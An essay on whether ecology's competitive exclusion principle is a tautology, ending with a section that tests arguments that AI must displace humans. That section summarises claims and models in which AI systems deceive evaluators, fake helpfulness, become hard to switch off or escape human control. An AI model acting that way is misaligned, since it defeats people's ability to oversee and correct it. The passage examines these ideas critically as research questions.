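birds. There were 418. The formula follows from the assumption that the growth rate stays constant, so no number of pheasants could refute it. But a count of 150 would have shown that the assumption was wrong for this island.

The same distinction answers the charge that the principle is only mathematics, since a prediction from an exclusion theorem can also fail. Pâslaru emphasizes the measurements that make such a prediction possible, such as how much phosphate each species needs. An anonymous reviewer objected that the mechanisms involved must themselves follow laws. Pâslaru answered that they follow laws of physics, chemistry and physiology rather than of ecology, a position close to Beatty's.

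### Exceptions to the exceptions

Eliot first objects to Weber's comparison with blood vessels. Vessels with elastin expand because they share an internal structure, but species with similar niches may have very little in common internally. Nightjars and insect-eating bats, for example, can compete for the same insects. The principle would therefore be what Waters calls a functional generalization, which describes what things do regardless of what they are made of. Waters regards these generalizations as true by definition, so the scheme Weber borrows from him would make the principle the tautology Weber wants to avoid.

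Eliot doesn't accept that result either, for the same reason he gave against Hardin, that ecologists have repeatedly tested the principle. This is reasonable evidence about what ecologists mean, but it doesn't settle what kind of statement the principle is. Fermat's last theorem was always a mathematical truth, yet before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, other mathematicians had checked it by computer for exponents up to four million.

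Eliot's main objection concerns Weber's list of exceptions. If the principle is true only "other things being equal", and nobody can say what the other things are, it may be empty. For example, someone could claim that, other things being equal, a tossed coin lands heads. Whenever it lands tails, something about the toss was different, so no toss can refute the claim, and the claim can't be used to predict any toss. Eliot argues that to avoid this problem, ecologists would have to know all the exceptions in advance, not just some of them.

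He doubts that ecologists have even the general understanding that Weber credits them with. Jonathan Silvertown concluded in 1983 that exclusion and niche separation were unimportant among the plants of limestone pavement, a habitat of bare, cracked rock. He thought regular disturbances might be the reason but could not be sure. The year before, Kullberg had found diverse communities of algae in a very uniform environment and called this paradoxical. If ecologists had a scheme for all the exceptions, cases like these should not have puzzled them so much.

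Eliot adds that the explanations of exceptions have exceptions of their own. He compares this to plugging a hole in a dam with a stopper that leaks. In Tilman's theory, for example, two species with equal R* values can coexist on one resource, but disease, predators or an oil spill could still eliminate one of them.

This last objection weakens the principle less than Eliot suggests. If an oil spill kills one of two equal competitors, that is an exception to the claim that equal competitors coexist, not to the principle's claim that unequal competitors cannot. The example does show that ecologists cannot use Tilman's theory to predict everything that will happen in a real lake, which is a problem for anyone who wants laws in order to deduce outcomes. Weber gives up on deducing outcomes when he settles for an abstract scheme, and Eliot replies that this was the main reason for wanting laws.

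Requiring a complete list may be too strict, however. The coin example is empty because the only evidence for a difference in the toss is that the coin landed tails. If an ecologist explains an exception by a fungus that attacks only the stronger plant, others can look for the fungus and remove it. Each such explanation is a new claim that could be wrong, even if nobody knows how many more will be needed.

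### Explaining without laws

Eliot thinks ecologists can explain the living world without laws, and takes his model from Tilman's 1988 book on plants. A plant has a limited amount of material to divide among its leaves, stem, roots and seeds. Annual plants put 50 to 70 percent into leaves, while slow-growing woody plants put in 1 to 6 percent. Tall forest trees may put in less than 1 percent because most of their material is in the trunk.

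A made-up example shows why no single division is best everywhere. Plant A is 80 percent leaf and 20 percent root, and plant B is half and half. Suppose that every percent of leaf captures enough light for one unit of growth. Every percent of root takes up enough nutrients for one unit on poor soil and four on rich soil. Each plant can grow only as much as its scarcer supply allows:

| | Light allows | Nutrients allow | Growth |
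|---|---|---|---|
| A on poor soil | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| B on poor soil | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A on rich soil | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B on rich soil | 50 | 200 | 50 |

A grows better on rich soil and B on poor soil. A plant that matched the better of the two on both soils would have to be 80 percent leaf and 50 percent root, which is impossible.

Eliot imagines a space of all possible plants and conditions. Physical limits and trade-offs like this one rule out parts of it, leaving only certain channels open to living plants, so he calls this **channeling explanation**. To explain the plants at a particular site, an ecologist adds the limits that apply there. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, for example, annuals give way to perennial grasses and later to woody plants. Experiments there supported the idea that the early stages depend on a trade-off between reaching new ground quickly and gathering nutrients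 well.

This approach does not require the competitive exclusion principle to be a law, so it can treat the principle as a useful claim with exceptions. A drought or an oil spill becomes another limit to add and no longer breaks a rule. But this approach can also become circular if an ecologist infers the limits from where the plants grow. "Plants grow where they can survive" is then as empty as "the fittest survive". Tilman avoids this by measuring leaves and roots, and by predicting that whenever plants recolonise an area, short species should at first give way to taller ones. An ecologist who found the opposite and then added a limit to explain it would be reasoning like Hardin's imaginary ecologist.

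### Causes without laws

Raerinne and Baedke (2015), in *Exclusions, Explanations, and Exceptions*, discussed whether the principle is causal and whether it is lawlike. According to Pâslaru, they follow Weber in treating it as describing a default state. He objects that they argue only in general terms, without using an ecological example to show how the principle helps answer a research question.

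Raerinne (2011), in *Generalizations and Models in Ecology*, had already argued that a generalization can explain without being a law. To explain, it must be **invariant**, meaning that it still holds when someone deliberately changes one of the things it connects. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so the connection is not invariant. Raerinne distinguishes invariance from **stability**, which is how far a generalization holds under different background conditions. The connection between barometer readings and storms is fairly stable, even though it does not explain why storms occur.

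Under this standard, an ecologist tests the principle by changing how much two niches overlap. The experiment in which extra acetate ended the coexistence of two *E. coli* strains comes close to this.

Invariance also gives a clear way to tell a causal claim from a definition. If "the same niche" just means that one species eliminates the other, no experiment can test the principle, because making two niches the same and eliminating a species would be the same act. But adding acetate to a culture is distinct from the bacterial counts a few days later, and it could have failed to affect them.

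On this view, whether the principle is a law matters less than how widely it holds. Mitchell, in *Pragmatic Laws*, likewise replaces Beatty's sharp distinction between laws and accidents with degrees of contingency. She would judge a generalization partly by how stable the conditions behind it are, and partly by how accurate and manageable it is. The principle might then be dependable for microbes in a chemostat but much less so for birds in a forest. This seems to describe the evidence better than a simple yes or no, but ecologists would still have to say when the principle should hold.

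### Does ecology have to satisfy Popper?

Many ecologists who called the principle unscientific appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that scientists should propose bold, universal claims and try to refute them, and that a single genuine counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He called a claim that survives its tests "corroborated", but he didn't think this gave any reason to believe it was true or even probable.

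Raerinne (2024), in *Popperian ecology is a delusion*, agrees that the principle fails this standard. Ecologists have spent a century finding conditions in which it should not hold, which they describe in vague terms such as "sufficient" dissimilarity and "intermediate" disturbance. In 1959 Hutchinson suggested a more precise rule, that similar species living together differ in the size of their feeding parts by a factor of about 1.3. For example, one bird might have a 10-millimetre bill and the other a 13-millimetre one. Raerinne writes that evidence refuted this rule, while the safer claim about "sufficient" differences survived.

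Raerinne is especially critical of Hutchinson's proposal that many similar algae coexist in lakes because changing conditions keep any one species from outcompeting the others. He calls this an excuse invented to save the principle, since Hutchinson had no prior evidence for it. The criticism is a little too harsh. Popper allowed scientists to add a hypothesis if it made a theory more testable, and Hutchinson's can be tested by keeping the algae in constant conditions to see whether species disappear.

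Ecologists might weaken the principle to say that complete competitors usually fail to coexist. Raerinne points out that no observation could deductively refute this claim, because the unexamined cases might all end in exclusion. Such a claim is not scientific by Popper's standard.

Raerinne concludes that Popper's standard is wrong for ecology. A lake manager needs the hypothesis with the best support in similar lakes, even if it has failed in deserts. A consistent follower of Popper could not recommend that hypothesis, because its failure in deserts would have refuted it and its successes in lakes would not count as support.

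He also argues that the ecologists who invoked Popper did not really follow him. Peters wanted to judge theories by how well they predict, but Popper rejected treating theories as mere tools, since a false theory can be useful. Others, such as Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff, asked whether chance alone could produce the patterns that ecologists attributed to competition. If chance fitted the data, they counted this against competition, but for Popper, failing to refute one hypothesis gives no reason to reject another.

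Giving up Popper's standard does help the principle against the complaint that it has exceptions. A claim that is usually true can gain or lose support even if no single case refutes it. Suppose that the species with the lower R* wins 90 percent of contests if Tilman's theory is roughly right, and 50 percent if it is useless. Take the 13 papers that two groups of reviewers counted differently, and treat each as one contest. If 12 support the theory, the result is about

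$$\frac{0.9^{12}\times 0.1}{0.5^{13}}\approx 230$$

times as probable if the theory is roughly right as if it is useless. If only 8 do, the result is about 28 times as probable if the theory is useless. Evidence can therefore count heavily against a claim that allows exceptions, provided that someone has said roughly how many to expect.

Rejecting Popper's standard does not answer the charge of circularity, because a test that the principle passes whatever happens is not evidence for it by any standard. Raerinne himself notes that philosophers who relied on induction asked for accurate definitions, clear predictions and rigorous tests centuries before Popper. An ecologist who predicts that species will coexist if their niches are "sufficiently" different, without giving a number, has not met those demands either.

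## Is it useful even if no observation can refute it?

A claim that no observation can refute may still help people decide what to look for. Armstrong and McGehee recount in *Competitive Exclusion* that in 1961 the American ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin thought the competitive exclusion principle was a tautology and not really a principle, and that it could serve only as a "rule of ecological procedure" for examining cases in which species coexist. An ecologist who follows this rule assumes that two coexisting species differ and looks for the difference.

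Hardin had called for much the same thing a year earlier, when he wrote that "every instance of apparent coexistence must be accounted for". He quoted an estimate that at least 99 percent of all species that ever evolved are extinct, which he thought most people found astonishing. He found it more remarkable that a million or so species, more or less in competition with each other, are alive at the same time.

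A rule is neither true nor false, so it can't be a tautology, but following it can still be a waste of time. "Always look for a difference" is good advice only if the differences that ecologists find explain something.

### What a simplified baseline is for

Geneticists have long worked with a baseline of this kind, the Hardy–Weinberg law. Suppose a gene has two variants with frequencies $p$ and $q$. If individuals mate at random in a very large population, without selection, mutation or migration, then the proportions with two copies of the first variant, one copy of each, and two copies of the second are

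$$p^2,\qquad 2pq,\qquad q^2.$$

This is algebra, and no real population meets the conditions exactly. But if both variants are equally common, half of the individuals should have one copy of each. A geneticist who expects 500 such plants in a sample of 1,000 and finds only 400 knows that at least one condition has failed, because chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Some of the plants may fertilize themselves. About a third of seeds would have to come from self-fertilization to explain the shortfall, which she can check by comparing the genes of seedlings with those of their mothers.

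An idealization is a deliberately simplified description that people use to learn from how real cases depart from it. The Hardy-Weinberg law gives a geneticist an exact expectation, so she can measure the departure, and a list of conditions, so she can check which of them failed. Ecologists get both from an exclusion theorem such as Volterra's, but neither from Hardin's statement that "complete competitors cannot coexist."

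The comparison also has a weakness, because a departure from competitive exclusion does not stand out the way a large departure from the Hardy–Weinberg proportions does. Many real populations come close to those proportions, but hardly any lake or forest comes close to having a single species.

### The paradox of the plankton

*The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) used the principle as a baseline for the algae that drift in lakes and seas. Most need light, carbon dioxide and the same dissolved nutrients. Their water is well stirred, and enrichment experiments had shown that it is very short of nutrients in summer, so competition should be severe. The principle implies that one species should outcompete the rest, yet tens of species live together.

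Hutchinson reasoned that the principle follows mathematically from a set of biological assumptions, so if its conclusion is false for plankton, at least one of the assumptions must be false. He considered whether species might live at different depths, where the light differs, but turbulence keeps most algae from staying at one level. Some algae need vitamins that others release, so a more efficient species may depend on a less efficient one. A predator that limits only one of two competitors may also let both persist. He thought the vitamin effect almost certainly occurs, but doubted that such effects could explain how tens of species coexist.

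His main suspect was the assumption of constant conditions. He compared the time that exclusion takes with the time in which the environment changes appreciably. Suppose that one species grows faster than another by 0.1 per unit of time. The ratio between them then changes a million-fold in

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000{,}000}{0.1}\approx 138$$

units. For bacteria in a laboratory the unit might be an hour, and the contest is over in six days, before anything changes. For birds it might be a year. Exclusion then takes more than a century, and the species that does better over the whole cycle of seasons wins. For algae it might be a day, so exclusion takes about four and a half months. By then the season has changed, and another species may have the advantage.

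Hutchinson also used this to explain the dispute. The principle's leading supporters had worked with laboratory organisms or with birds and other vertebrates, whereas its main critics had studied insects in the field, many of which breed at the awkward intermediate speed.

Hutchinson's explanation could have been wrong, and he reported evidence against the simplest version of it. If changing conditions determine which species wins, a run of unfavourable conditions should sometimes eliminate one. But shells in the mud of Linsley Pond, Connecticut, suggest that the same common diatoms lived there together for very long periods. Hutchinson suggested that many drifting algae in fresh water may come from populations on the lake bed and the shore. That would help explain why the number of species had almost no correlation with lake size (−0.019) in fifteen Indonesian lakes. This is weak support,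 because many other explanations also fit a correlation near zero.

According to *Why plankton communities have no equilibrium* (2003), few ideas in aquatic ecology have prompted more research than Hutchinson's paradox. In 2008, Elisa Benincà and colleagues reported that populations in a plankton community from the Baltic Sea rose and fell enormously even though the community was kept under constant laboratory conditions for more than six years. Plankton can therefore stay away from equilibrium without changes in the weather. This weakens Hutchinson's particular explanation but supports his broader idea that such communities never reach equilibrium.

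He did not claim that the principle was indispensable. Someone with greater insight, he wrote, might have seen further into the problem without it.

### MacArthur's warblers

The most famous search for a hidden difference involved five warbler species that breed together in the conifer forests of the north-eastern United States. All are small, similarly built and mainly insect-eating in summer, and some ornithologists thought they had the same niche, according to Stanford University's *MacArthur's Warblers*. For his doctoral research, published in 1958, Robert MacArthur divided the trees into 16 zones by height and position along the branch, and recorded where each bird fed. Cape May warblers, for example, fed mostly near the top, while yellow-rumped warblers spent much more of their time lower down.

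MacArthur also recorded how the birds moved. *Extensions and limitations of MacArthur (1958)* (Sherry and Kent, 2022) notes that the bay-breasted warbler was the most deliberate searcher and so probably found more caterpillars and other well-hidden prey. MacArthur inferred that the five species ate partly different food, and that each therefore limited its own numbers more than it limited the others'.

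He had little direct evidence for either step, and he acknowledged that the available information on diet indicated that the species shared some foods. He also did not think he was testing the principle. He wrote that if it means that species coexist only when each inhibits itself more than it inhibits the others, "there can be no exceptions to it". Under that definition, field studies simply list the ways species divide up resources, which is very close to Slobodkin's rule of procedure.

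Later researchers confirmed that the birds feed differently. Penn State's *Foraging on the wing* (2025) reports feeding observations of 13 warbler species made over 20 years in northern New York. The species differed strongly in where and how they fed, and this matched differences in their bodies. Birds with longer leg bones tended to feed near the ground, and smaller birds hovered more. Leg bones are a useful check because they are measured without reference to which species live together.

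The evidence supports the inference about food much less well. The same team identified prey from DNA in the birds' droppings. More than three-quarters of the samples contained the most common insect in the area, a snipefly, and more than half contained an invasive weevil. *Re-assessing niche partitioning in MacArthur's Warblers* (Miller, Wood and colleagues, 2022), which described this work earlier, reported 2,882 kinds of invertebrate in all and found that close relatives ate similar prey regardless of where they foraged. Sherry and Kent likewise found that five warbler species wintering in Jamaica ate many of the same ants and beetles, although they foraged in different places.

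These results do not show that the birds compete strongly. Two warblers that catch the same kind of fly on different branches reduce each other's supply only if the flies move between branches. Birds that share a food may also depend on it to different degrees. *Dietary Niches and Their Consequences for Five Insectivorous Passerines* reports that the diets of five northern songbirds overlapped moderately, but that a diet with a smaller share of caterpillars reduced fitness only in blue tits and, less severely, in great tits.

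Miller and colleagues still think differences in feeding position are a key reason the warblers can live together. In Sherry and Kent's more detailed account, all the warblers eat the easy prey until it becomes scarce, and each species then benefits from being good at catching prey that is harder to reach. In Jamaica, worm-eating warblers pull crickets and spiders out of hanging dead leaves, and black-and-white warblers pick bark lice off trunks. Sherry and Kent name six conditions that would establish competition between the birds, and concede that they cannot yet show that all six hold.

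The rule led MacArthur to a real difference, but nobody has shown that the birds can coexist because of it. The obvious test is to remove one species and see whether the others move into its part of the tree and raise more young, but this is hard to do. When ornithologists removed breeding male warblers from spruce woods around 1950, more birds moved in than had been there at the start.

The rule has worked better with microbes, as with the two strains of *E. coli* whose coexistence ended when researchers added acetate.

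### Did the principle make ecologists ask the wrong question?

Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022), in *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, accept that the principle is true by analysis, but think it has led ecologists to treat communities of many species as a mystery, although they are everywhere. Ecologists who expect exclusion have to prove that each of these communities is possible, usually by measuring competition and inferring coexistence from it instead of studying coexistence directly. Of the 100 most cited recent articles on diversity and coexistence, 30 opened by presenting diversity as an unsolved puzzle and named understanding coexistence as a main aim.

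The method also has practical limits. Most experiments test species in pairs, although other species can change how the pair interacts. They cover only a few of the resources that might matter and one or two complications at a time, such as predators or a variable climate. Simha and colleagues surveyed recent studies and found that on average only 41 percent of the pairs tested met the criteria for stable coexistence. The most common result was that no pair in a study met them.

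That figure is their best evidence. Where such pairs have lived together for centuries, the tests have been predicting extinctions that do not happen. Some pairs may persist only because new seeds keep arriving or because a third species helps, and in others one species may be slowly excluding the other. But ecologists have to find out which explanation applies, and they know there is something to explain only because the criteria gave a definite prediction that seems to conflict with what happens in nature.

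Simha and colleagues also trace the assumptions of scarcity and winner-takes-all struggle to political economy. Darwin took the idea of a struggle for existence partly from Thomas Malthus's writing on human population and food, and Hardin compared exclusion to the growth of a monopoly. In their view, Hardin made the biological claim look true by resting it on an economic one. They overstate his reliance on economics. Hardin presented monopoly as an application of the principle, referred readers to calculus and set theory for the proof, and called a story he told about a bank "very strange economics but quite normal biology".

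An idea's origin may affect how much attention the alternatives get, but it doesn't determine whether the idea is true. Simha and colleagues counted articles on coexistence and found that mutualism, other positive interactions and neutral theory each received roughly a tenth as much attention as competition. The imbalance is striking, though nobody knows what the right proportions would be.

Simha and colleagues propose a "coexistence principle" as a remedy. Ecologists would start from the idea that the persistence of many species in one area is often unsurprising, because environments and communities vary so much. They would then look for causes of low diversity, and a uniform environment would become part of the explanation for exclusion. Simha and colleagues compare this to a proposal in genetics to drop a null hypothesis because the data overwhelmingly reject it.

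Asking what lowers diversity is a good idea, but the new baseline rules out even less than the old one, since no community could contradict the claim that coexistence is "often unsurprising". The abundance of coexisting species is also weaker evidence for this baseline than it looks, because species that were excluded long ago can no longer be counted. Simha and colleagues grant that attempts to explain departures from exclusion have been fruitful, and they recommend more.

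### Squirrels, wasps and flatworms

If competition hardly ever eliminates a species in the wild, coexistence needs no special explanation and Slobodkin's rule loses its purpose. Some critics accept that species compete but think competition is usually too weak and intermittent to exclude any of them, and they dispute three well-known field cases.

The first case involves wasps of the genus *Aphytis*, which attack California red scale, an insect pest of citrus trees. Entomologists brought new species of the wasp to southern California, and these largely replaced the earlier ones. But the species also differ in how well they survive extreme temperatures, so climate may have contributed. In the second case, North American grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in most of England. Grey squirrels carry a virus that seldom harms them but often kills red squirrels. The third case involves flatworms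 in lakes.

The virus could eliminate red squirrels even if the two species ate entirely different food. The squirrels, like Park's beetles, which ate each other's eggs, may therefore provide little evidence about complete competitors. The alternative explanations also need testing, because accepting a climate explanation merely because it is possible is no better than accepting a competition explanation for the same reason.

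Competition also appears to be fairly common in the field. Joseph Connell, who was sceptical of loose appeals to competition, reviewed field experiments in 1983 and found competition in about two-fifths of them. Outright exclusion is harder to document. Real and colleagues describe an experiment that introduced two lizard species to three Adriatic islands. One species displaced the other on the first island, the reverse happened on the second, and both survived on the third. An ecologist who predicted exclusion on every island, or on none, would have been wrong.

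### Diamond's island birds

In 1975, the ecologist Jared Diamond proposed seven "assembly rules" for the birds of islands near New Guinea. Some similar species never shared an island, although each lived on several, and Diamond thought competition was a main reason. Simmons (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Writing a Reply Paper*, presents Connor and Simberloff's 1979 reply to Diamond as a model because it showed that each rule was untestable, tautological or no better than chance at explaining the facts.

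The charge of tautology fits at least one of Diamond's assembly rules. Diamond wrote that permissible combinations of species resist invaders that would turn them into forbidden combinations. If "forbidden" means only that nobody has found the combination, no observation can refute the rule.

The argument about chance is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that 100 bird species each live on 7 of 20 islands, and that each settled at random. The probability that a given pair shares no island is

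$$\binom{13}{7}\bigg/\binom{20}{7}\approx 0.022.$$

Taken alone, a pair of species that shared no island would look like good evidence of competition. But 100 species make 4,950 pairs, and about 110 of those should share no island just by chance. A naturalist who picked the striking cases from the records would find plenty.

Diamond had good replies, some of them made with Michael Gilpin. To simulate chance, Connor and Simberloff had shuffled the birds among the islands but kept the real number of species on each island and the real number of islands for each species. If competition had already reduced those numbers, its effects were still present in the supposedly random islands. Connor and Simberloff had also analysed all the birds together, so thousands of pairs unlikely to compete, such as a pigeon and a kingfisher, could obscure any pairs similar enough to compete. Diamond also had evidence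 beyond the species lists, since some birds used a wider range of habitats on islands where a similar species was missing.

Simmons is therefore too quick to treat the matter as closed. Connor and Simberloff were right that Diamond needed to compare his pattern with chance, and Diamond was right that their model of chance could hide what he was looking for. Both problems are smaller if researchers first use diet and body size to predict which pairs of species should avoid each other. With 20 such pairs in the example, fewer than one on average would be entirely separate by chance, so finding eight would be strong evidence that something other than chance kept them apart.

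### Explanations that can fail

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists may reasonably shield a central idea from refutation, as long as the hypotheses they add to protect it predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. If the additions only explain away each failure after it happens, the research is degenerating. By this standard, an irrefutable principle can be a useful baseline if the explanations it prompts can be refuted. Hutchinson's appeal to changing seasons and the acetate explanation for *E. coli* both meet that condition, unlike the claim that coexisting competitors must differ somehow.

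Real and colleagues tried to build such a risk into the principle. They rate each place's suitability for each species from 0 to 1, and take the lower rating as its suitability for both. Where this is high, there should be enough for both species. Where it is low, at least one would struggle even without a competitor. Exclusion should occur in between, so competing species should share places of intermediate suitability less often than separate predictions for each species would imply. This was true in about two-thirds of comparisons of native and introduced deer in Great Britain.

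This is a testable prediction for any one pair of deer. But Real and colleagues concluded that the successful comparisons identify the pairs and areas in which competitive exclusion operates. If a success shows that exclusion occurred and a failure shows only that it did not, no observation of deer can refute the general claim. To make it refutable, Real and colleagues would have to say beforehand, perhaps from the animals' diets, which pairs should exclude each other.

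The habit of searching for differences needs a similar check. Hardin's imaginary ecologist looks for a hidden difference only when both species survive. Suppose he instead examined 20 pairs that had coexisted and 20 in which one species had eliminated the other, without knowing which were which. If he found a difference that seemed important in 18 of the coexisting pairs and 17 of the others, such differences would not help explain coexistence. He would have good reason to keep looking for them if he found one in 18 of the coexisting pairs but only 4 of the others.

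## Must AI displace humans, or does that claim assume its conclusion?

Hardin thought the competitive exclusion principle was indispensable to economics as well as ecology. He wrote that any competitor knows unrestrained competition will leave only one victor. A businessman who expects to be that victor may praise "rugged individualism". One who doubts he will win will try to restrain competition, perhaps by forming a cartel with his rivals. Workers do something similar when they form unions. A businessman can also sell a slightly different product and protect it with a patent, which Hardin compared to ecological differentiation. Society may also outlaw monopolies or regulate them, because a monopoly gives its owner the power to extend it.

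Hardin found an early version of this idea in an 1883 review by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who considered two merchants selling identical products. Whichever merchant charges less gets all the business. If the product costs one merchant 9 dollars to supply and the other 10, the first can charge 9.90 and keep every customer. If it costs both exactly 10 dollars, neither can undercut the other without losing money, and both may stay in business. The economic version therefore also depends on an axiom of inequality.

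*Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (2025) borrows equations for competing species to model how people compete for income. It treats exclusion as an empirical finding, although Hardin had said facts could not establish it.

In most of Hardin's economic examples, people stop the contest before it ends. He called the conclusion of competition "naturally" inevitable, and put that word in quotation marks because laws and agreements can prevent it. Anyone who uses the principle to argue that AI must displace humans has to explain why people won't stop that contest too.

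### Arguments from the fate of other species

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared robots to an invading species in his book *Robot*. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes his claim that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec's example was the joining of North and South America. Northern mammals, which he thought had slightly more effective metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

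Moravec thought superior robots would affect humans in the same way "in a completely free marketplace". Robotic industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and drive their prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. But he added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while.

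*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) relies on natural selection instead of competitive exclusion. It argues that selection acts on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, and that AI systems meet all three conditions. Hendrycks predicts that companies and armies will copy whichever systems work best, including systems that deceive people or are hard to switch off. He expects the most influential AIs to pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

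Hendrycks defines fitness as how widely a system spreads, so fitter AIs spread more by definition. His argument still has content because he also lists traits that should help a system spread, such as being useful, merely appearing useful, and being hard to deactivate. Researchers can look for these traits before they know which systems will succeed.

Selection among AI systems determines which systems people copy, but not what happens to the people. To connect the two, Hendrycks compares human and machine abilities. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, it effectively has 11 days to plan for each second of conversation. He also treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AIs over humans. But automation shows only that a machine has replaced someone at a task, and people who lose their jobs do not necessarily die out.

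AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out the argument that humans dominate other species because of their superior cognitive abilities, that AI will surpass those abilities, and that humans will therefore lose control of the future. The page quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the intuition behind this but calls the argument "very far from airtight logic". The objections it lists include that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them, and that humans may owe their position more to accumulated culture than to individual intelligence.

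This argument does not depend on competitive exclusion, and its conclusion is different, because chimpanzees and gorillas still exist even though they have little control over their future. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes closer to exclusion in another passage that AI Impacts quotes. He writes that two species will conflict if both want something that only one can have, such as being the dominant species. But a species can survive without being dominant.

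*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes humans and AI agents as two species competing for finite resources under "survival of the fittest", but only when the agents are driven to survive. It predicts that altruistic agents will come into conflict when the people they serve do.

In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi applies the competitive exclusion principle to AI. He calls it "Gause's law" and takes it to cover any two species that share a limiting resource. He argues that AI systems don't have to want anything for the principle to apply, because bacteria exclude each other without wanting to. He expects AIs to run on solar power, which needs land that people use to grow food, so humans would risk being "paneled out".

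### When the argument assumes its conclusion

It is circular to argue that AI will replace humans because the two are complete competitors, and that they are complete competitors because AI can replace humans. None of these writers argues exactly that, but a few steps in their arguments come close.

Bardi says that Neanderthals and three other human species vanished because their niches overlapped too much with ours. He offers no evidence of this overlap except that they vanished. Disease or a changing climate might also have contributed. He could avoid this circular reasoning by comparing what each species ate and where it lived before they met, using the chemistry of their bones and the remains at their camps.

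Bardi also places humans and AIs in a single niche of "symbol-manipulating creatures". But symbols don't run out, and one person writing a proof or poem doesn't leave fewer for everyone else. Two species can also share an ability without sharing a limiting factor. Bats and birds both fly, but many of them eat entirely different food. Bardi's argument about land is stronger, because land can run short.

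Moravec's phrase "superior competitors" has a similar problem. If "superior" means "the one that survives", his rule is true by definition. He named traits that biologists could compare, but the passage gives no measurements of them. His example also has exceptions, since about a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, still live in the Americas, and one has spread north into Canada.

### Four premises to check

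A version of the argument that avoids this circle needs four premises:

1. Humans and AI systems share a limiting factor.
2. The supply of that factor is bounded.
3. AI systems have a lasting advantage in securing it.
4. Nothing checks the winner before the loser is gone.

If all four premises are true, AI will displace humans for the same reason that the alga with the lower R* displaces its rival. The argument is valid, but its premises may be false. People can look for evidence about each one without waiting to see whether humans or AI survive.

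Electricity is an obvious candidate for a limiting factor shared by humans and AI. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of data centres at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. The agency projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Homes and data centres share this resource, but that doesn't mean it limits both humans and AI. As with nitrogen for grasses, the test is whether adding more leads to growth. More electricity would probably allow companies to run more data centres, but it would be unlikely to make the human population grow, since many countries with plenty of electricity have too few births to keep their populations steady.

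People would starve without land for food, so it is a better candidate than electricity for the limiting resource. Anyone making the argument also has to say what AI would displace humans from. Electricity might limit a country's factories and living standards long before it limited its population, so higher electricity bills caused by AI would not be evidence of coming extinction.

**A bounded supply.** A finite resource can still grow for a long time. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand from data centres rose by 17 percent that year, or about 70 TWh, while total electricity demand rose by 3 percent. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that China's demand rose by 5.1 percent to just over 9,500 TWh, and that this was 58 percent of the world's increase. The world's increase was therefore roughly

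$$\frac{9500-9500/1.051}{0.58}\approx 795 \text{ TWh.}$$

So everyone else used about 725 TWh more than the year before, even as data centres expanded.

The same figures give a rough idea of when data centres would start to leave less for others. They used about 1.8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025. Suppose their demand kept growing by 17 percent a year and the total supply by 3 percent. Once their share reached 3/17, or about 17.6 percent, they would take the whole of each year's increase, and everyone else's use would begin to fall. That would take

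$$\frac{\ln(17.6/1.8)}{\ln(1.17/1.03)}\approx 18 \text{ years.}$$

One year's growth rates are a poor basis for an 18-year forecast. The agency's own projection for 2030 implies growth of about 14 percent a year, and companies that need more power can pay for new power stations. But a calculation like this at least makes clear what would have to happen and by when.

An AI that thinks faster than a person would not necessarily win a contest over scarce resources. In the chemostat example, the species that grew faster when food was plentiful lost when food was scarce. For AI and humans, the comparable measurement would be how little energy or land each needs to maintain itself. Bardi points out that biological brains are slower than computers but need much less energy.

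In a market, however, land goes to whoever pays most, so the side that needs less does not automatically win. If a hectare earns 1,000 dollars a year from wheat and could earn 3,000 from solar panels that power AI, the owner installs the panels. When many owners do this, wheat becomes scarce, and people who can afford it bid up the price until wheat also earns 3,000 dollars a hectare. If people have no income, they cannot bid, and the land goes to solar panels.

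Moravec's argument therefore depends on both what robots can do and who has money. People who own land or shares in robotic companies, or who receive a share of the taxes, would grow richer as prices rose. Governments already collect figures on incomes and ownership, so they could check whether most people were losing the means to buy food. A single measurement would not be enough, because the advantage has to last as long as exclusion takes, and AI is improving quickly.

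The claim that AI must displace humans assumes that nothing checks the winner. Laws, taxes and restrictions on AI could prevent displacement if they work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens if people limit the copying of AI systems that they judge to be acting only for themselves. In one example, helping humans reduces an AI system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. Human evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the systems that have neither faked their behaviour nor escaped.

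In this example, selection favours helpful systems only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a condemned system's copies. With a weaker penalty, systems do better by not helping. Fakers do better if the penalty is stronger, because evaluators never catch them but sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake.

Even a successful check may not last. Suppose that people lift the restrictions, that helping reduces growth by 5 percent in each generation of AI systems, and that 50 such generations pass in one human generation. If people then reward helpful and selfish systems alike, the number of helpful systems relative to selfish ones falls to

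$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.077$$

of its starting value, apart from the effect of occasional shared failures. Researchers could study this check in advance by giving evaluators systems whose behaviour is already known and counting the mistakes.

The claim that a superior AI will get round any law, tax or evaluation is circular if the only reason given is that superior competitors always win. A better argument would describe how the AI gets round a particular check, so that others could test whether that method works.

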